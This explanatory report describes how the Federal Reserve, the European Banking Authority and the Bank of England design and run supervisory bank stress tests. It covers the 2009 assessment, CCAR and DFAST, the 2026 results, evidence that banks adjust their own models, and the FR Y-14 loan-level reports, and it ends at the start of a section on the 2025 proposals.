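# Supervisory bank stress tests: how regulators build and run their own models, and what government AI evaluators can learn from them

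## What a supervisory stress test is and how the Federal Reserve came to run one

In a supervisory stress test, a bank's supervisor projects how much the bank would lose and earn in a hypothetical crisis and how much capital it would have left. The Federal Reserve, which is both the US central bank and the supervisor of the country's large banking groups, runs such a test every year with its own models. It publishes each bank's results and uses them to help set how much capital the bank must hold. The test began as an emergency measure in early 2009, during a banking crisis, and Congress made it permanent the following year.

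### Capital, risk-weighted assets and the CET1 ratio

A bank pays for its loans and securities mostly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with its shareholders' money, which is the core of its capital. Losses come out of the shareholders' money first, so depositors and other lenders are safe as long as some of it remains. The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) gives the usual reason for holding capital, which is to reassure depositors, creditors and the bank itself that a surge in losses will not stop the bank from lending or endanger its customers' savings.

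How much capital is enough depends on what the bank owns. Regulators therefore give each type of asset a risk weight and compare capital with the weighted total. Take an invented bank with $100 billion of assets and the long-standing US weights:

| Asset | Amount ($ billion) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury bonds | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Home mortgages | 40 | 50% | 20 |
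| Business loans | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Total | 100 | | 60 |

The bank funds these assets with $84 billion of deposits, $10 billion of its own bonds and $6 billion of common shareholders' equity. Common shareholders' equity makes up most of what regulators call common equity tier 1 capital, or CET1. The CET1 ratio is CET1 capital divided by risk-weighted assets, here 6 / 60, or 10 percent. If the bank sold $10 billion of Treasury bonds and lent the money to businesses, its equity would stay the same, but its risk-weighted assets would rise to $70 billion and its CET1 ratio would fall to 8.6 percent.

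The US minimum is 4.5 percent. After the 2007–09 crisis the Federal Reserve added a fixed buffer of 2.5 percent, so a bank like this one needed 7 percent and had more than that.

### How a stress test differs from a capital rule and from a forecast

A fixed minimum capital ratio applies to the balance sheet as it stands on the reporting date. In a stress test, the supervisor starts from the same balance sheet and estimates how low the ratio would fall in a hypothetical recession. Suppose that over two years the invented bank loses a tenth of its business loans, or $4 billion, while the rest of its business brings in $1 billion after costs. Its equity falls to $3 billion, its risk-weighted assets to $56 billion and its ratio to 5.4 percent.

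A stress test can distinguish banks that look identical under the ordinary rule. Credit card loans carry the same 100 percent weight as business loans, so a bank with $40 billion of card balances in place of the business loans would also report a ratio of 10 percent. But in 2009, supervisors gave banks loss rates for a severe two-year recession of 18 to 20 percent for credit cards and 5 to 8 percent for business loans. On $40 billion, the business lender would lose at most $3.2 billion, while the card lender would lose at least $7.2 billion, more than its entire equity. Card lending also earns more interest, so a stress test has to project income as well as losses.

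A stress test projects what would happen to banks if the economy followed an unlikely and severe path, rather than forecasting the most likely one. The Federal Reserve said in 2009 that its loss estimates came from a "what-if" exercise and that the economy was virtually certain not to follow either of its scenarios exactly. The projections are therefore hard to check. Unless a recession of comparable depth arrives, a bank's actual losses reveal little about whether the projected ones were right.

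### The 2009 assessment

In late February 2009, when investors were unsure which large banks could survive the recession, US supervisors began examining the 19 largest bank holding companies (the parent companies that own banks) all at once. The Federal Reserve ran the exercise, called the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program, or SCAP, together with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks (Federal Reserve, 2009). The 19 companies held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system and more than half of the loans. More than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists worked on the program, according to *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* by Bernanke (2009), the Federal Reserve's chairman at the time.

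The supervisors gave the banks two scenarios for 2009 and 2010. One followed the consensus forecast, and the "more adverse" one was a deeper and longer recession. They supplied a range of plausible loss rates for each type of loan, such as 3 to 4 percent for prime mortgages and 21 to 28 percent for subprime ones in the more adverse case. Each bank then estimated its own losses and revenue, and could depart from the ranges if it had evidence that its loans were different. Supervisors reviewed these estimates, compared them with their own benchmarks and set the final figures.

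In the more adverse scenario, the 19 banks would lose $599.2 billion over the two years. The projected loss rate on loans was 9.1 percent, higher than in any two-year period since 1920, including the Depression. The banks had $362.9 billion of other resources, mainly revenue, to absorb losses. Supervisors set two targets for the end of 2010. Tier 1 capital, which includes common equity and some preferred shares, had to exceed 6 percent of risk-weighted assets, and the common equity within it had to exceed 4 percent. Ten of the 19 banks fell short, by a total of $185 billion as of the end of 2008. Almost all of the shortfall was in common equity, because these banks had enough Tier 1 capital overall but too much of it in forms other than common shares.

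At the end of 2008, all 19 banks met the regulatory minimums, many by a wide margin.

By the time the results came out on 7 May 2009, asset sales, conversions of other capital into common equity and better first-quarter revenue had covered $110.4 billion of the gap, leaving $74.6 billion to raise. The banks that were short had a month to draw up a plan and until early November to carry it out. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the assessment was part of the government's financial rescue, the Troubled Asset Relief Program, and a bank that could not raise the money privately could turn to the Treasury. Supervisors normally keep their findings about individual banks confidential, because bad news can scare off the investors and depositors that a weak bank needs. Here they named the banks that were short, but they could also point to the Treasury as a source of money, which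 matters for judging the decision to publish.

The accuracy of the loss estimates was harder to judge. The Federal Reserve said they fell near the middle of the range of other analysts' estimates, but acknowledged that many of those estimates covered different periods or scenarios and were not directly comparable.

### CCAR and DFAST

The supervisors presented the 2009 buffer as a one-time measure, not a new capital standard. Two permanent programs followed, and their acronyms are often confused.

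In 2011 the Federal Reserve began the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review, or CCAR, a yearly review of large banks' capital plans. A capital plan covers a bank's capital policy, how it assesses its capital needs, and the dividends and share buybacks it intends to make over the next nine quarters.

Section 165(i) of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, requires the Dodd-Frank Act stress tests (DFAST). According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), paragraph (1) requires the Federal Reserve to test large banks itself and publish a summary of the results, and paragraph (2) requires large banks to run their own tests. The Federal Reserve adopted the rules that put both paragraphs into effect in 2012.

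DFAST is a test, and CCAR is a review that uses it. According to the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2019), both used the same projections of losses and revenue at the time. For DFAST, the Federal Reserve then applied the same standard assumptions about dividends and buybacks to every bank, while for CCAR it used each bank's planned payouts. The invented bank above shows why this could matter. Its ratio falls to 5.4 percent under stress if it buys back no shares. If it had planned to spend $1 billion on buybacks, its equity would end at $2 billion and its ratio at 3.6 percent, below the 4.5 percent minimum, so it could pass the test with a payout plan it could not afford.

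CCAR also included an assessment that involved no projections. The Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2014* (2014) warned that a bank could meet every required ratio and still have its plan rejected on other grounds, such as the quality of its planning. According to the Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review Summary Instructions 2020* (2020), this power would continue after January 2021 only for a bank whose plan the Federal Reserve rejected on those grounds in 2020. Also in 2020, the stress capital buffer, a capital requirement that the Federal Reserve calculates for each bank from its test result and planned dividends, replaced much of the process of approving or rejecting plans. The annual exercise is still called CCAR.

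### Who takes the test, and who runs what

Under a law of 2018, the Federal Reserve must test banks with $250 billion or more in assets every year and those between $100 billion and $250 billion "periodically". Its own rules sort the banks more finely, into four categories:

| Category | Banks | Federal Reserve's test | Bank's own test | Banks in the 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | US banks of global systemic importance | Every year | Every year | 8 |
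| II | $700 billion or more in assets, or $75 billion or more in cross-border activity | Every year | Every year | 1 |
| III | $250 billion or more in assets, or $75 billion or more in nonbank assets, short-term wholesale funding or off-balance-sheet exposure | Every year | Even-numbered years | 12 |
| IV | Other banks with $100 billion or more in assets | Even-numbered years | None | 11 |

Categories II to IV also include the US holding companies of foreign banks, such as Barclays and UBS. The Federal Reserve can test a bank more or less often than the table shows, and a Category IV bank can volunteer for an odd-numbered year. This is why the number of banks varies from year to year, with 22 taking part in 2025 and 32 in 2026.

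For its own test, the Federal Reserve chooses the scenario, builds or selects the models and makes the projections. The banks supply detailed data about their loans, securities and finances. In the company-run tests, the banks apply their own models to the Federal Reserve's scenarios. For their capital plans, they must also design at least one stress scenario that fits their business, because a credit card lender and a trading house face different risks and a common scenario will not test every bank's weaknesses. The banks' results help supervisors judge how well each bank understands its own risks, but they do not set the buffer.

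Each annual test begins with scenarios and ends with a capital requirement for each bank. For the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2025) published draft scenarios for comment in October 2025, and the final versions must reach the banks by 15 February. Banks submit their capital plans, including their own projections, in early April. The Federal Reserve meanwhile uses its models to project nine quarters ahead from the banks' balance sheets at the end of the previous year, and publishes the results in June. It uses each bank's result to calculate the stress capital buffer, which is at least 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. In 2025 it announced the final requirements on 29 August, and they took effect on 1 October (Federal Reserve, 2025). For Goldman Sachs, the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists a 4.5 percent minimum, a 3.4 percent stress capital buffer and a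 3.5 percent surcharge for systemic importance, which add up to a total requirement of 11.4 percent.

The last step did not happen in 2026 because the Federal Reserve (2026) voted in February to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that had been through public comment. On 30 September the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized rules to open the test to more public scrutiny and make the resulting requirements less volatile, so parts of this calendar may change.

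### The 2026 result

The 2026 scenario was a severe global recession in which unemployment rises to 10 percent, house prices fall by 30 percent, commercial property prices by 39 percent and share prices by 58 percent. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected that the 32 banks would lose more than $708 billion, including roughly $200 billion on credit cards and $160 billion on business loans. Their combined CET1 ratio would fall from 12.8 to 11.2 percent, and every bank would stay above the 4.5 percent minimum. The banks tested in 2009 started with common equity of about 5.3 percent of risk-weighted assets, under an older definition.

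A drop of 1.6 points is smaller than in any test from 2020 to 2025, when the drop ranged from 1.8 to 2.8 points. Projected loan losses rose from 2025 to 2026 because the banks had lent more and some parts of the scenario were harsher (Federal Reserve, 2026). Higher projected interest income more than offset this increase, so the smaller drop does not simply mean that banks held safer assets. The banks had earned more interest in 2025, and the models carry recent earnings forward into the projection. Interest rates also fell less in the 2026 scenario than in the 2025 one. The two years are harder to compare because the number of banks tested rose from 22 to 32.

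## Who should run the models: banks, supervisors or both

The Federal Reserve sets each bank's capital buffer from projections it makes with its own models. Other authorities give banks a bigger role. In the EU, banks project their own losses and supervisors check them, while the Bank of England makes its own estimates and also collects the banks'. A bank's projected loss helps determine how much capital it must hold, and therefore how much it can pay its shareholders, so a bank that runs the models has some influence over its own requirement.

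### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

Baudino, Goetschmann and colleagues (2018) compared stress tests in the euro area, Japan, Switzerland and the United States in *Stress-testing banks*. They call a test top-down if a public authority makes the projections with its own data, assumptions and models. In a bottom-up test, each bank makes the projections with its own models, often for a scenario the authority sets for all banks. A hybrid combines the two. Some supervisors project certain items for all banks and leave the rest to the banks, while others estimate the same losses as the banks and then settle on a final figure. In the 2009 US assessment, an early hybrid, banks made the estimates and supervisors set the final numbers.

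| | Top-down | Bottom-up | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the scenario | The supervisor | Usually the supervisor | The supervisor |
| Who runs the models | The supervisor | Each bank | Both |
| Who may overrule the result | Only the supervisor itself | The supervisor, after reviewing the bank's figures | The supervisor, with its own estimates as a benchmark |
| What it costs | Detailed data and modelling staff at the supervisor | Modelling staff at every bank and reviewers at the supervisor | Much of both |

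Authorities assign about four full-time staff to their stress tests in Switzerland, more than 40 in the United States and more than 300 in the euro area, according to Bank for International Settlements counts cited by the ABA Banking Journal (2023), the magazine of the American Bankers Association. Some of the gap comes from the number of banks, since the euro area test covered more than 100 when Baudino and colleagues studied it. Checking each bank's work probably also takes more people than running one set of models over all the banks. These counts leave out the banks' own staff, and the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, reported in 2017 that banks still struggled to find enough resources and good data for stress testing.

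A bottom-up test also limits how many scenarios an authority can run. According to Baudino and colleagues, the euro area's supervisors used a single adverse scenario because a second would have strained both the banks and the people checking their figures. The Swiss central bank regularly ran about five with its own models.

### The Federal Reserve: two sets of projections, one that counts

In the US, the Federal Reserve runs a top-down test and the banks run a bottom-up test on the Federal Reserve's scenarios, but only the top-down result feeds into the buffer. As Niepmann and Stebunovs note in *Modeling Your Stress Away* (2018), the Federal Reserve's models use the same estimated parameters for every bank. If two banks hold mortgages with the same recorded characteristics, the Federal Reserve projects the same losses on them, even if one bank has good reason to think its borrowers are more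 reliable. That bank cannot substitute its own projection.

### The European Banking Authority: the banks' models within common limits

The European Banking Authority (EBA) coordinates a test of the largest EU banks every two years and writes the common method. The scenario draws on risks identified by the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, and on assessments by the EBA and the European Central Bank (ECB). Each bank projects its capital three years ahead. Its supervisor (the ECB for the largest euro area banks) reviews the projections, compares them with those from a "challenger" model and can require changes before confirming the final figures.

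The EBA's *2025 EU-wide stress test* (2025) covered 64 banks with about 75 percent of the EU's bank assets. In the adverse scenario, EU output falls by 6.3 percent between 2024 and 2027, unemployment rises by 5.8 percentage points and share prices halve in the first year. The banks would lose €547 billion, and their combined CET1 ratio would fall from 15.8 to 12.1 percent. No bank would fall below its CET1 requirement, though one would miss its requirement for capital relative to total, unweighted exposures.

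The common method leaves banks less freedom than the term bottom-up suggests. They must assume that the size and mix of their balance sheets stay the same, so a bank cannot project that it would protect itself by shrinking. The method also sets minimum losses for parts of the projection, such as trading. A top-down model has projected banks' fee income since 2023, and in 2025 the EBA also centralised projections of net interest income, which is the interest a bank earns minus the interest it pays. Banks now supply the starting figures, and binding formulas produce the projections. The EBA said this would make results easier to compare and lower costs, and that the banks' own projections had often been close to the method's limits anyway.

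The banks' models therefore mattered most for loan losses, which made up €394 billion of the €547 billion in total losses. The income that absorbed many of those losses came largely from the central projections. This income helps explain why the CET1 ratio fell by less than in 2023, when it dropped 4.8 percentage points in a scenario of broadly similar severity.

In 2020 the EBA proposed a more radical change, splitting the test into two legs, one of them using the banks' internal models. It dropped the idea in favor of the hybrid, Risk.net reported in *Banks relieved as EBA punts on dual-track stress tests*. Supervisors have tightened their checks instead. In 2025 the ECB visited banks during the exercise for the first time to examine the quality of their figures, according to *Supervisory stress testing expectations and impacts on European banks*, a paper by FIS, which sells software to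 banks.

The EBA has some evidence that banks' projections need checking. It compared the losses from misconduct, such as fines and compensation, that banks projected in the mild baseline scenario of 2023 with their actual losses in 2023 and 2024. Banks tended to underestimate their 2024 losses. The comparison covers only one type of loss over two years, but it is a rare case in which the economy stayed close enough to a test scenario to compare the two directly.

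### The Bank of England: two estimates and a committee

The Bank of England's most recent exercise, the 2025 Bank Capital Stress Test, covered the largest UK banking groups, which account for 75 percent of lending by UK banks (Bank of England, *Stress testing the UK banking system*). The Bank wrote the scenario. According to its launch statement, as carried by FF News, both its own estimates and the banks' would inform the results, which would in turn inform capital buffers for the banking system and for individual banks. Staff wrote up the results under the guidance of two of the Bank's policy committees (Bank of England, *Financial Stability Report*, 2025). The final figures therefore depend partly on officials' judgement about two sets of estimates, which makes them harder for an outsider to reproduce than the output of a single model.

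In the scenario, UK house prices fall by 28 percent, unemployment peaks at 8.5 percent and the Bank of England's interest rate reaches 8 percent. The banks' combined CET1 ratio would drop from 14.5 to 11 percent in the first year, according to Mortgage Solutions' *UK banks able to support economy if house prices plummet* (2025). That would still leave them about £60 billion above their combined minimums and systemic buffers, London South East reported. Barclays came closest to its own threshold, with a ratio that would fall to 9.3 percent, 2.1 points above the threshold, according to Risk.net's *Barclays runs closest to capital hurdles in BoE stress test*.

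The Bank of England does not involve the banks in stress testing every year. In 2024 it paused its annual test and ran a desk-based exercise instead, as Feldberg (2024) told a US congressional committee.

Capital ratios fell by 3.7 points in the EU test, 3.5 in the UK test and 1.6 in the 2026 US test. These figures are weak evidence of which design is toughest, because the tests use different projection periods and capital rules, and their scenarios differ in severity and in the direction of interest rates.

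### Evidence that banks adjust their models

Niepmann and Stebunovs, two economists at the Federal Reserve, examined how European banks' models changed between the EBA tests of 2014 and 2016. They could not see the models, so they estimated how each bank's projected losses responded to economic conditions. For this they used the projected loss rates that the EBA publishes for each bank by country, loan type, scenario and year.

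For each country, they first combined GDP growth, unemployment and inflation into one index, weighting each variable by its estimated effect on loss rates. They then estimated this relationship for each bank:

log(l / (1 − l)) = α + β × F

Here l is the projected loss rate, F is the country's index, α is the bank's general level of losses and β is how strongly its losses respond to the economy. They estimated the equation separately for 2014 and 2016, and for household and corporate loans, using the same 50 banks. They could then calculate what losses the 2014 models would have produced in 2016, and vice versa.

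| | 2014 scenario and loans | 2016 scenario and loans |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 models | €254 billion | €237 billion |
| 2016 models | €387 billion | €179 billion |

With the 2016 scenario and loans, the 2016 models projected €58 billion less in losses than the old models, a cut of about a quarter. With the 2014 scenario and loans, they would have projected much higher losses than the old models, so they were not simply more lenient. Each year's models gave the lowest losses for that year's scenario and loans.

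Some of the change was legitimate, because a bank that has moved to safer borrowers should project lower losses in the same recession. Niepmann and Stebunovs therefore removed the part they could attribute to changes in the risk weights of banks' loans. The rest averaged 1.7 percent of a bank's CET1 capital, and 15 percent at the ten banks that benefited most. For the invented bank in the previous section, which has a CET1 ratio of 10 percent, these amounts would add about 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points to its ratio under stress. The average effect is small, but the effect at the top ten banks is large compared with a typical buffer.

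The pattern across banks also points to deliberate adjustment. Banks whose projected losses would have risen most under the new scenario tended to have the model changes that lowered losses most. The link was stronger for countries that made up a larger share of a bank's loans, where a model change would have more effect on the bank's total losses. Investors seem to have noticed the changes. In the two days after the 2016 results came out, a bank whose model changes cut its projected losses by 10 percent earned a share return about 0.2 percentage points higher. The cost of insuring such banks' debt against default also rose, although this result was statistically weaker. Niepmann and Stebunovs attribute these reactions to shareholders gaining and lenders losing when a bank can hold less capital for the same risk.

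Estimation error could account for some of the gap, because the models are reconstructions from published results and the 2014 reconstruction has to extrapolate when applied to the 2016 scenario. This error would matter most for the ten banks, which the researchers picked because their reductions were the largest. Supervisors approve the published figures, and Niepmann and Stebunovs acknowledge that they cannot separate the banks' changes from those negotiated with supervisors. Another reason for caution is that the 2016 models predicted actual loan losses about as well as the 2014 ones, or slightly better.

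*Back-testing European stress tests* (Philippon and colleagues, 2017) used the same estimation method on the 2011 and 2014 tests and reached a more favorable view. Banks' projected losses predicted their actual losses well, with no general bias by bank size or type of ownership, though there was some sign of underestimation in countries with weaker banking systems. The two findings are compatible because a set of models can rank banks sensibly in one year while individual banks still adjust their models from one test to the next.

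### Independence and knowledge of the bank's own loans

If a supervisor applies the same models to every bank, differences in projected losses come from the banks' loans and businesses or from errors in the models, not from one bank's optimism. The supervisor can also run more scenarios and account for how one bank's problems spread to others, which a bank modelling only itself would miss.

However, supervisors have their own interests. Niepmann and Stebunovs summarize a 2015 working paper in which Bird and colleagues found signs that the Federal Reserve's published projections were too favorable to large banks and too harsh on poorly capitalized ones.

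The case for using banks' own models is that a bank knows its business better than its supervisor does. Baudino and colleagues accept that top-down models may miss features of a particular bank. When the EBA took over the interest income projections in 2025, it partly allowed for this by exempting items related to banks' hedging from the formulas. Building the models can also help a bank manage itself better, and the Basel Committee found that banks were increasingly using their stress testing resources for risk management and strategic planning.

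A bank's incentive to build a good model depends on how the result is used. A bank that uses a projection to decide how much to lend wants it to be accurate. If the supervisor uses the same projection to set a capital requirement, the bank also gains from projecting low losses. The US system separates these uses, so a bank cannot reduce its buffer by projecting smaller losses. But a bank has less to gain from careful work on a projection that does not affect its requirement, so supervisors have to insist on quality in other ways.

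### Does one official model make all banks alike?

Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, warned in 2016 of a "model monoculture", in which banks and authorities rely on the same models and so share their errors. Baudino and colleagues raise this as a risk of disclosing the models, but the concern also applies to unpublished ones, because banks may learn from repeated results which assets an official model treats leniently and buy more of them.

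An official model does not by itself stop banks from using different models for their own decisions. The largest US banks must also run their own stress tests, which preserves some variety as long as supervisors reward careful projections that differ from the official ones. Otherwise, the safest course for a bank is to imitate the official result.

A bottom-up test doesn't guarantee variety either. Before 2025 the EU's banks ran their own interest income projections, and many ended up near the same limits. Separate models only protect the system if their errors differ, and Niepmann and Stebunovs' results suggest that many banks' errors may lean the same way, toward lower losses. The objection to relying on a single supervisory model is therefore weaker but still serious, because if the Federal Reserve underestimates credit card losses, it sets every card lender's buffer too low at the same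 time.

### What a hybrid can and cannot fix

Two independent estimates can expose a problem that neither would show alone. If a bank projects half the property loan losses that its supervisor does, either the bank knows something the supervisor doesn't or its model is too lenient, and the supervisor can ask which. Baudino and colleagues conclude that combining the designs may make results more robust. The Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics (2026) recommends that banks and supervisors each build their own models and run them at the same time.

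But supervisors were already comparing banks' projections with their own models in the 2016 EU test, and this did not stop the changes that Niepmann and Stebunovs found. They also found that banks with thin capital buffers improved their models' accuracy more than others, perhaps because supervisors watched them more closely. Scrutiny may therefore work, but mainly where a supervisor is already worried. A hybrid also needs a rule for settling disagreements. If the final figure is negotiated, a bank has a reason to start with a low one.

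Comparing a bank's estimate with the supervisor's does not reveal errors that both share. Both estimates use the same scenario, so neither will include losses from a risk that the scenario leaves out. They may also use the same data. If a bank has put a risky loan into a safe category and the supervisor sees only the category totals, the loan will look safe in both estimates.

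## The loan-level data that lets supervisors model independently

A supervisor that sees only category totals has to rely on the bank for details of the individual loans. Suppose two banks have each made 100 mortgages on houses worth $400,000 each. One lent $300,000 on every house, while the other lent $240,000 on half of its houses and $360,000 on the rest. Both report $30 million of mortgages, and at both the average loan is 75 percent of the house's value.

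House prices then fall by 30 percent, as in the 2026 scenario, so each house is worth $280,000. One borrower in ten defaults at each bank, and at the second bank half the defaults are on small loans and half on large ones. The first bank loses $20,000 on each of ten houses, a total of $200,000 before legal costs. The second loses nothing on its small loans and $80,000 on each of five large ones, a total of $400,000.

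With only the totals, a supervisor would project the same loss for both banks. It could question the second bank's estimate, compare it with other banks' estimates and demand a higher figure, but it could not work out for itself which bank was riskier. To do that, it would need the size of each loan and the value of each house.

The Federal Reserve collects such details through the FR Y-14, a set of confidential reports that holding companies with $100 billion or more in assets must file. The Federal Reserve's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice of changes to the reports, puts the number of filers at 35, slightly more than the 32 banks in the 2026 test.

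### Monthly, quarterly and annual reports

The letter at the end of each report's name gives its frequency.

| Report | Main contents | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|
| FR Y-14M (monthly) | Home mortgages, home equity loans and credit lines, US credit cards | One record for each loan or card account, plus totals for each portfolio |
| FR Y-14Q (quarterly) | Corporate and commercial property loans, car and small business loans, securities, trading positions, exposures to trading partners, revenue | Single loans for corporate and commercial property lending; grouped figures for much of the rest |
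| FR Y-14A (annual) | The bank's own projections of income, losses and capital, and its planned capital transactions | Line items in projected accounts |

Each report consists of schedules, which are separate forms for different types of business. A bank files many of the monthly and quarterly schedules only if it has enough of that business. A Category I bank, meaning a US bank of global systemic importance, must file such a schedule if its average holdings of the relevant asset over the last four quarters exceed either $5 billion or 5 percent of its Tier 1 capital. For example, if its average car lending reaches $6 billion at the end of June, it must file the car loan schedule for September. Banks have to track the thresholds themselves because the Federal Reserve does not warn existing filers that they have crossed one.

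The corporate loan schedule covers the loan, its collateral and the borrower's finances, with fields such as the type of security, the collateral's market value and the borrower's debts. For commercial property, banks also report the size of the building. They will soon report the size of hospitals and other healthcare properties in beds instead of square feet. A bank commenting on the form had pointed out that lenders measure such properties in beds.

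For trading, a bank reports its positions in one schedule and its exposures to trading partners, or counterparties, in another. The counterparty schedule includes the bank's largest counterparties and the amounts it expects them to owe at future dates. It also includes estimates of how much the bank's allowance for counterparties' possible default would change if interest rates or other market variables moved. These trading data are less independent of the bank than the mortgage data, because expected future exposures come from the bank's own model, while mortgage balances are facts in its records. The Federal Reserve partly deals with this by fixing assumptions. From the end of 2026, for example, all banks must assume when they estimate changes in the allowance that closing out a failed counterparty's trades takes ten business days.

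In the annual report, banks file their own stress test projections and list the capital instruments they plan to issue or redeem. If a bank later pays its shareholders more than it planned, it has to file the part on capital instruments again within 15 days.

Supervisors also need historical data for their models, because the link between unemployment and defaults only becomes visible over several years. A bank that starts reporting must therefore supply past figures for its revenue and consumer loans. The Federal Reserve now limits this history to the five years before the bank's first report. This lowers the cost of starting to report, but the data may not include a recession.

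### One mortgage, from the bank's system to the loss model

A hypothetical borrower owes $300,000 on a house, falls behind on the payments and agrees on a repayment plan with the bank. The bank's loan system holds the balance, interest rate, payment record, location of the house and its value when the bank made the loan. Each month the bank copies these details into one row of the FR Y-14M schedule for first mortgages, which are loans with the first claim on the house if the borrower defaults.

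The bank has to translate its own records into the Federal Reserve's codes. One field records the type of any arrangement to help the borrower catch up. While a repayment plan runs, the bank enters the code for that type of plan. It enters a zero in the month after the borrower completes the plan, then leaves the field blank from the next month on, as it does for a borrower who never needed help. Confusing a zero with a blank would misstate when a borrower recovered, and a bank asked the Federal Reserve to spell out the difference. Anyone studying the loan later also has to look at the earlier months, because a blank could mean that the borrower recovered or never fell behind.

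The bank then sends the row to the Federal Reserve with the rows for its other mortgages. Automated "edit checks" flag entries that look wrong or inconsistent, and the bank takes questions about them to an analyst at its regional Reserve Bank.

The Federal Reserve's mortgage model combines the row with the scenario's paths for unemployment and house prices. It estimates how likely the borrower is to default and how much of the balance the bank would then lose. If the chance of default over the projection period were 5 percent and the loss 25 percent of the balance, the expected loss would be 0.05 × 0.25 × $300,000, or $3,750. The bank's projected mortgage loss is the sum of these expected losses over all its mortgages. The calculation uses the bank's data but not its opinion of the borrower.

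### Missing and unreliable data

The Federal Reserve's models cannot use a characteristic that a bank has not reported. A bank may leave a field blank if the information is unavailable or does not apply. But the Federal Reserve expects reports to be as complete as possible and says it will follow up with a bank that omits something relevant.

When a bank fails to supply data that a model needs, or reports it wrongly, the Federal Reserve's policy is to substitute a conservative value, such as a loss rate near the high end of those at other banks. Suppose the invented bank with $60 billion of risk-weighted assets cannot provide usable records for $5 billion of loans. If a typical loss rate is 4 percent and the conservative one is 9 percent, the projected loss on those loans rises from $200 million to $450 million. The extra $250 million would lower the bank's CET1 ratio under stress by about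 0.4 percentage points before tax.

This gives banks a reason to report well only if their loans are better than the substitute value implies. A bank whose loans would lose 12 percent, more than the substitute value assumes, would gain from having bad records. Supervisors therefore still need to ask why data are missing, even when the substitute value is conservative.

Complete data can also mislead. A bank must report the value of the collateral on a secured corporate loan, but if it does not revalue the collateral regularly, it reports the value from when it made the loan. A loan can therefore look well protected even if the building securing it has since lost half its value. Even if the model allows for a future fall in prices, it may not account for the fall that has already happened.

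Ambiguous instructions are another source of error. Banks can submit questions about the forms to the Federal Reserve, which had a backlog of 89 by the time of its 2026 notice. It answered 76 and sent three back for clarification. The banks withdrew the others or the Federal Reserve dealt with them elsewhere. While a bank waits for an answer, it has to follow its own best reading of the instructions. Two banks could then report the same loan differently, and a common model would treat the discrepancy as a difference in risk.

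The Federal Reserve has closed some of these gaps. Banks will classify a credit card by the office that holds the account instead of by where the customer lives, so a US office's card for a customer in Canada counts as domestic. Comparable reporting is harder to achieve for the most detailed categories of lending. The Federal Reserve wanted banks to report whether corporate borrowers had broken any covenants, the conditions in their loan contracts. Banks objected that many covenants were vague and missing from their financial systems, so the Federal Reserve limited the new field to financial covenants, such as a cap on debt relative to earnings. It argues that breaches are worth tracking because they are more common than missed payments and happen well before them.

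### What the records can reveal across banks

Because many banks report on the same form, the Federal Reserve can study borrowers whose debts are spread across the banking system. For example, a private equity firm might control a dozen companies that between them borrow from eight banks. Each bank's public accounts include these loans only in a total for business lending, so no outsider could add up how much the banking system has lent to that owner's companies. Each bank knows mainly about its own loans.

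Starting with the reports for 31 December 2026, banks must state whether a corporate borrower has a controlling "financial sponsor" of this kind and, if so, give the sponsor's name and legal entity identifier, a standard code for organizations. The Federal Reserve will then be able to match the codes to add up loans to companies with the same sponsor across all reporting banks, and study what would happen to each bank if that sponsor ran into trouble.

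The total will still be incomplete because banks report a sponsor only if it owns at least 25 percent of the borrower, and only the largest one if there are several. It also excludes loans from banks with less than $100 billion in assets and from lenders outside the banking system.

Another change covers banks' lending to those other lenders, which supervisors call nondepository financial institutions because they provide finance without taking deposits. From the same date, banks must report the finances of many such borrowers and classify them in more detail. One commenter asked the Federal Reserve to publish the data so that others could watch for risks to the financial system. The Federal Reserve refused because the reports are confidential supervisory information. Outside researchers therefore cannot rerun the official models on the banks' actual loans and must rely on cruder public data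 for independent checks.

### What the reporting costs

The Federal Reserve estimates that the FR Y-14 takes banks a total of 774,828 hours a year. That averages about 22,000 hours for each of the 35 filers, or roughly eleven people working full time. The hours vary widely, because a bank with mortgages, cards and a trading business files many more schedules than one that mainly lends to companies.

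Banks complain about changes to the forms as much as about the routine reporting. For each new field, they have to find the information, alter their computer systems and test the results. In June 2024 the Federal Reserve proposed a set of changes and wanted most of them in place for the September 2024 reports. One commenter asked for four quarters from the final notice instead. The Federal Reserve published that notice in May 2026 and set most of the changes for the end of December.

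In the nearly two years between the proposal and the final notice, the Federal Reserve dropped several planned changes. It dropped an extra year-end report on counterparties after a commenter said the figures barely differed from those banks already submitted for the market shock. It also dropped a field on how corporate loans are repaid over time and a requirement to report the fees a bank actually collects on a loan. Banks must still report the fees they charge, because a loan with a low interest rate and high fees earns more than its rate suggests, and better fee data may improve the revenue projections. The remaining revisions add 12,989 hours a year, less than 2 percent of the total.

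In 2024 the Federal Reserve proposed collecting the more detailed data on nonbank lenders, but it will have none to analyze until early 2027. A supervisor that depends on standard reports can model familiar risks in great detail but may wait years for the first systematic data on a new one. It can request information from individual banks sooner, but the answers are less comparable.

Banks support collecting some new data. One commenter asked for fields showing whether a bank had bought protection against a borrower's default. Another wanted more information about stakes in small business investment companies, which are funds that finance small firms, so that the Federal Reserve could reconsider the loss rate it applies to them. Banks have an interest in reporting anything that could lower their projected losses. This does not make the data less valid, but it makes their requests a poor guide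 to which risks the forms leave out.

### The changes proposed in 2025

In October 2025, the Federal Reserve separately proposed removing items it no longer needed and adding data for its revised models. *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a staff memo to the Federal Reserve's governors, describes the main changes.

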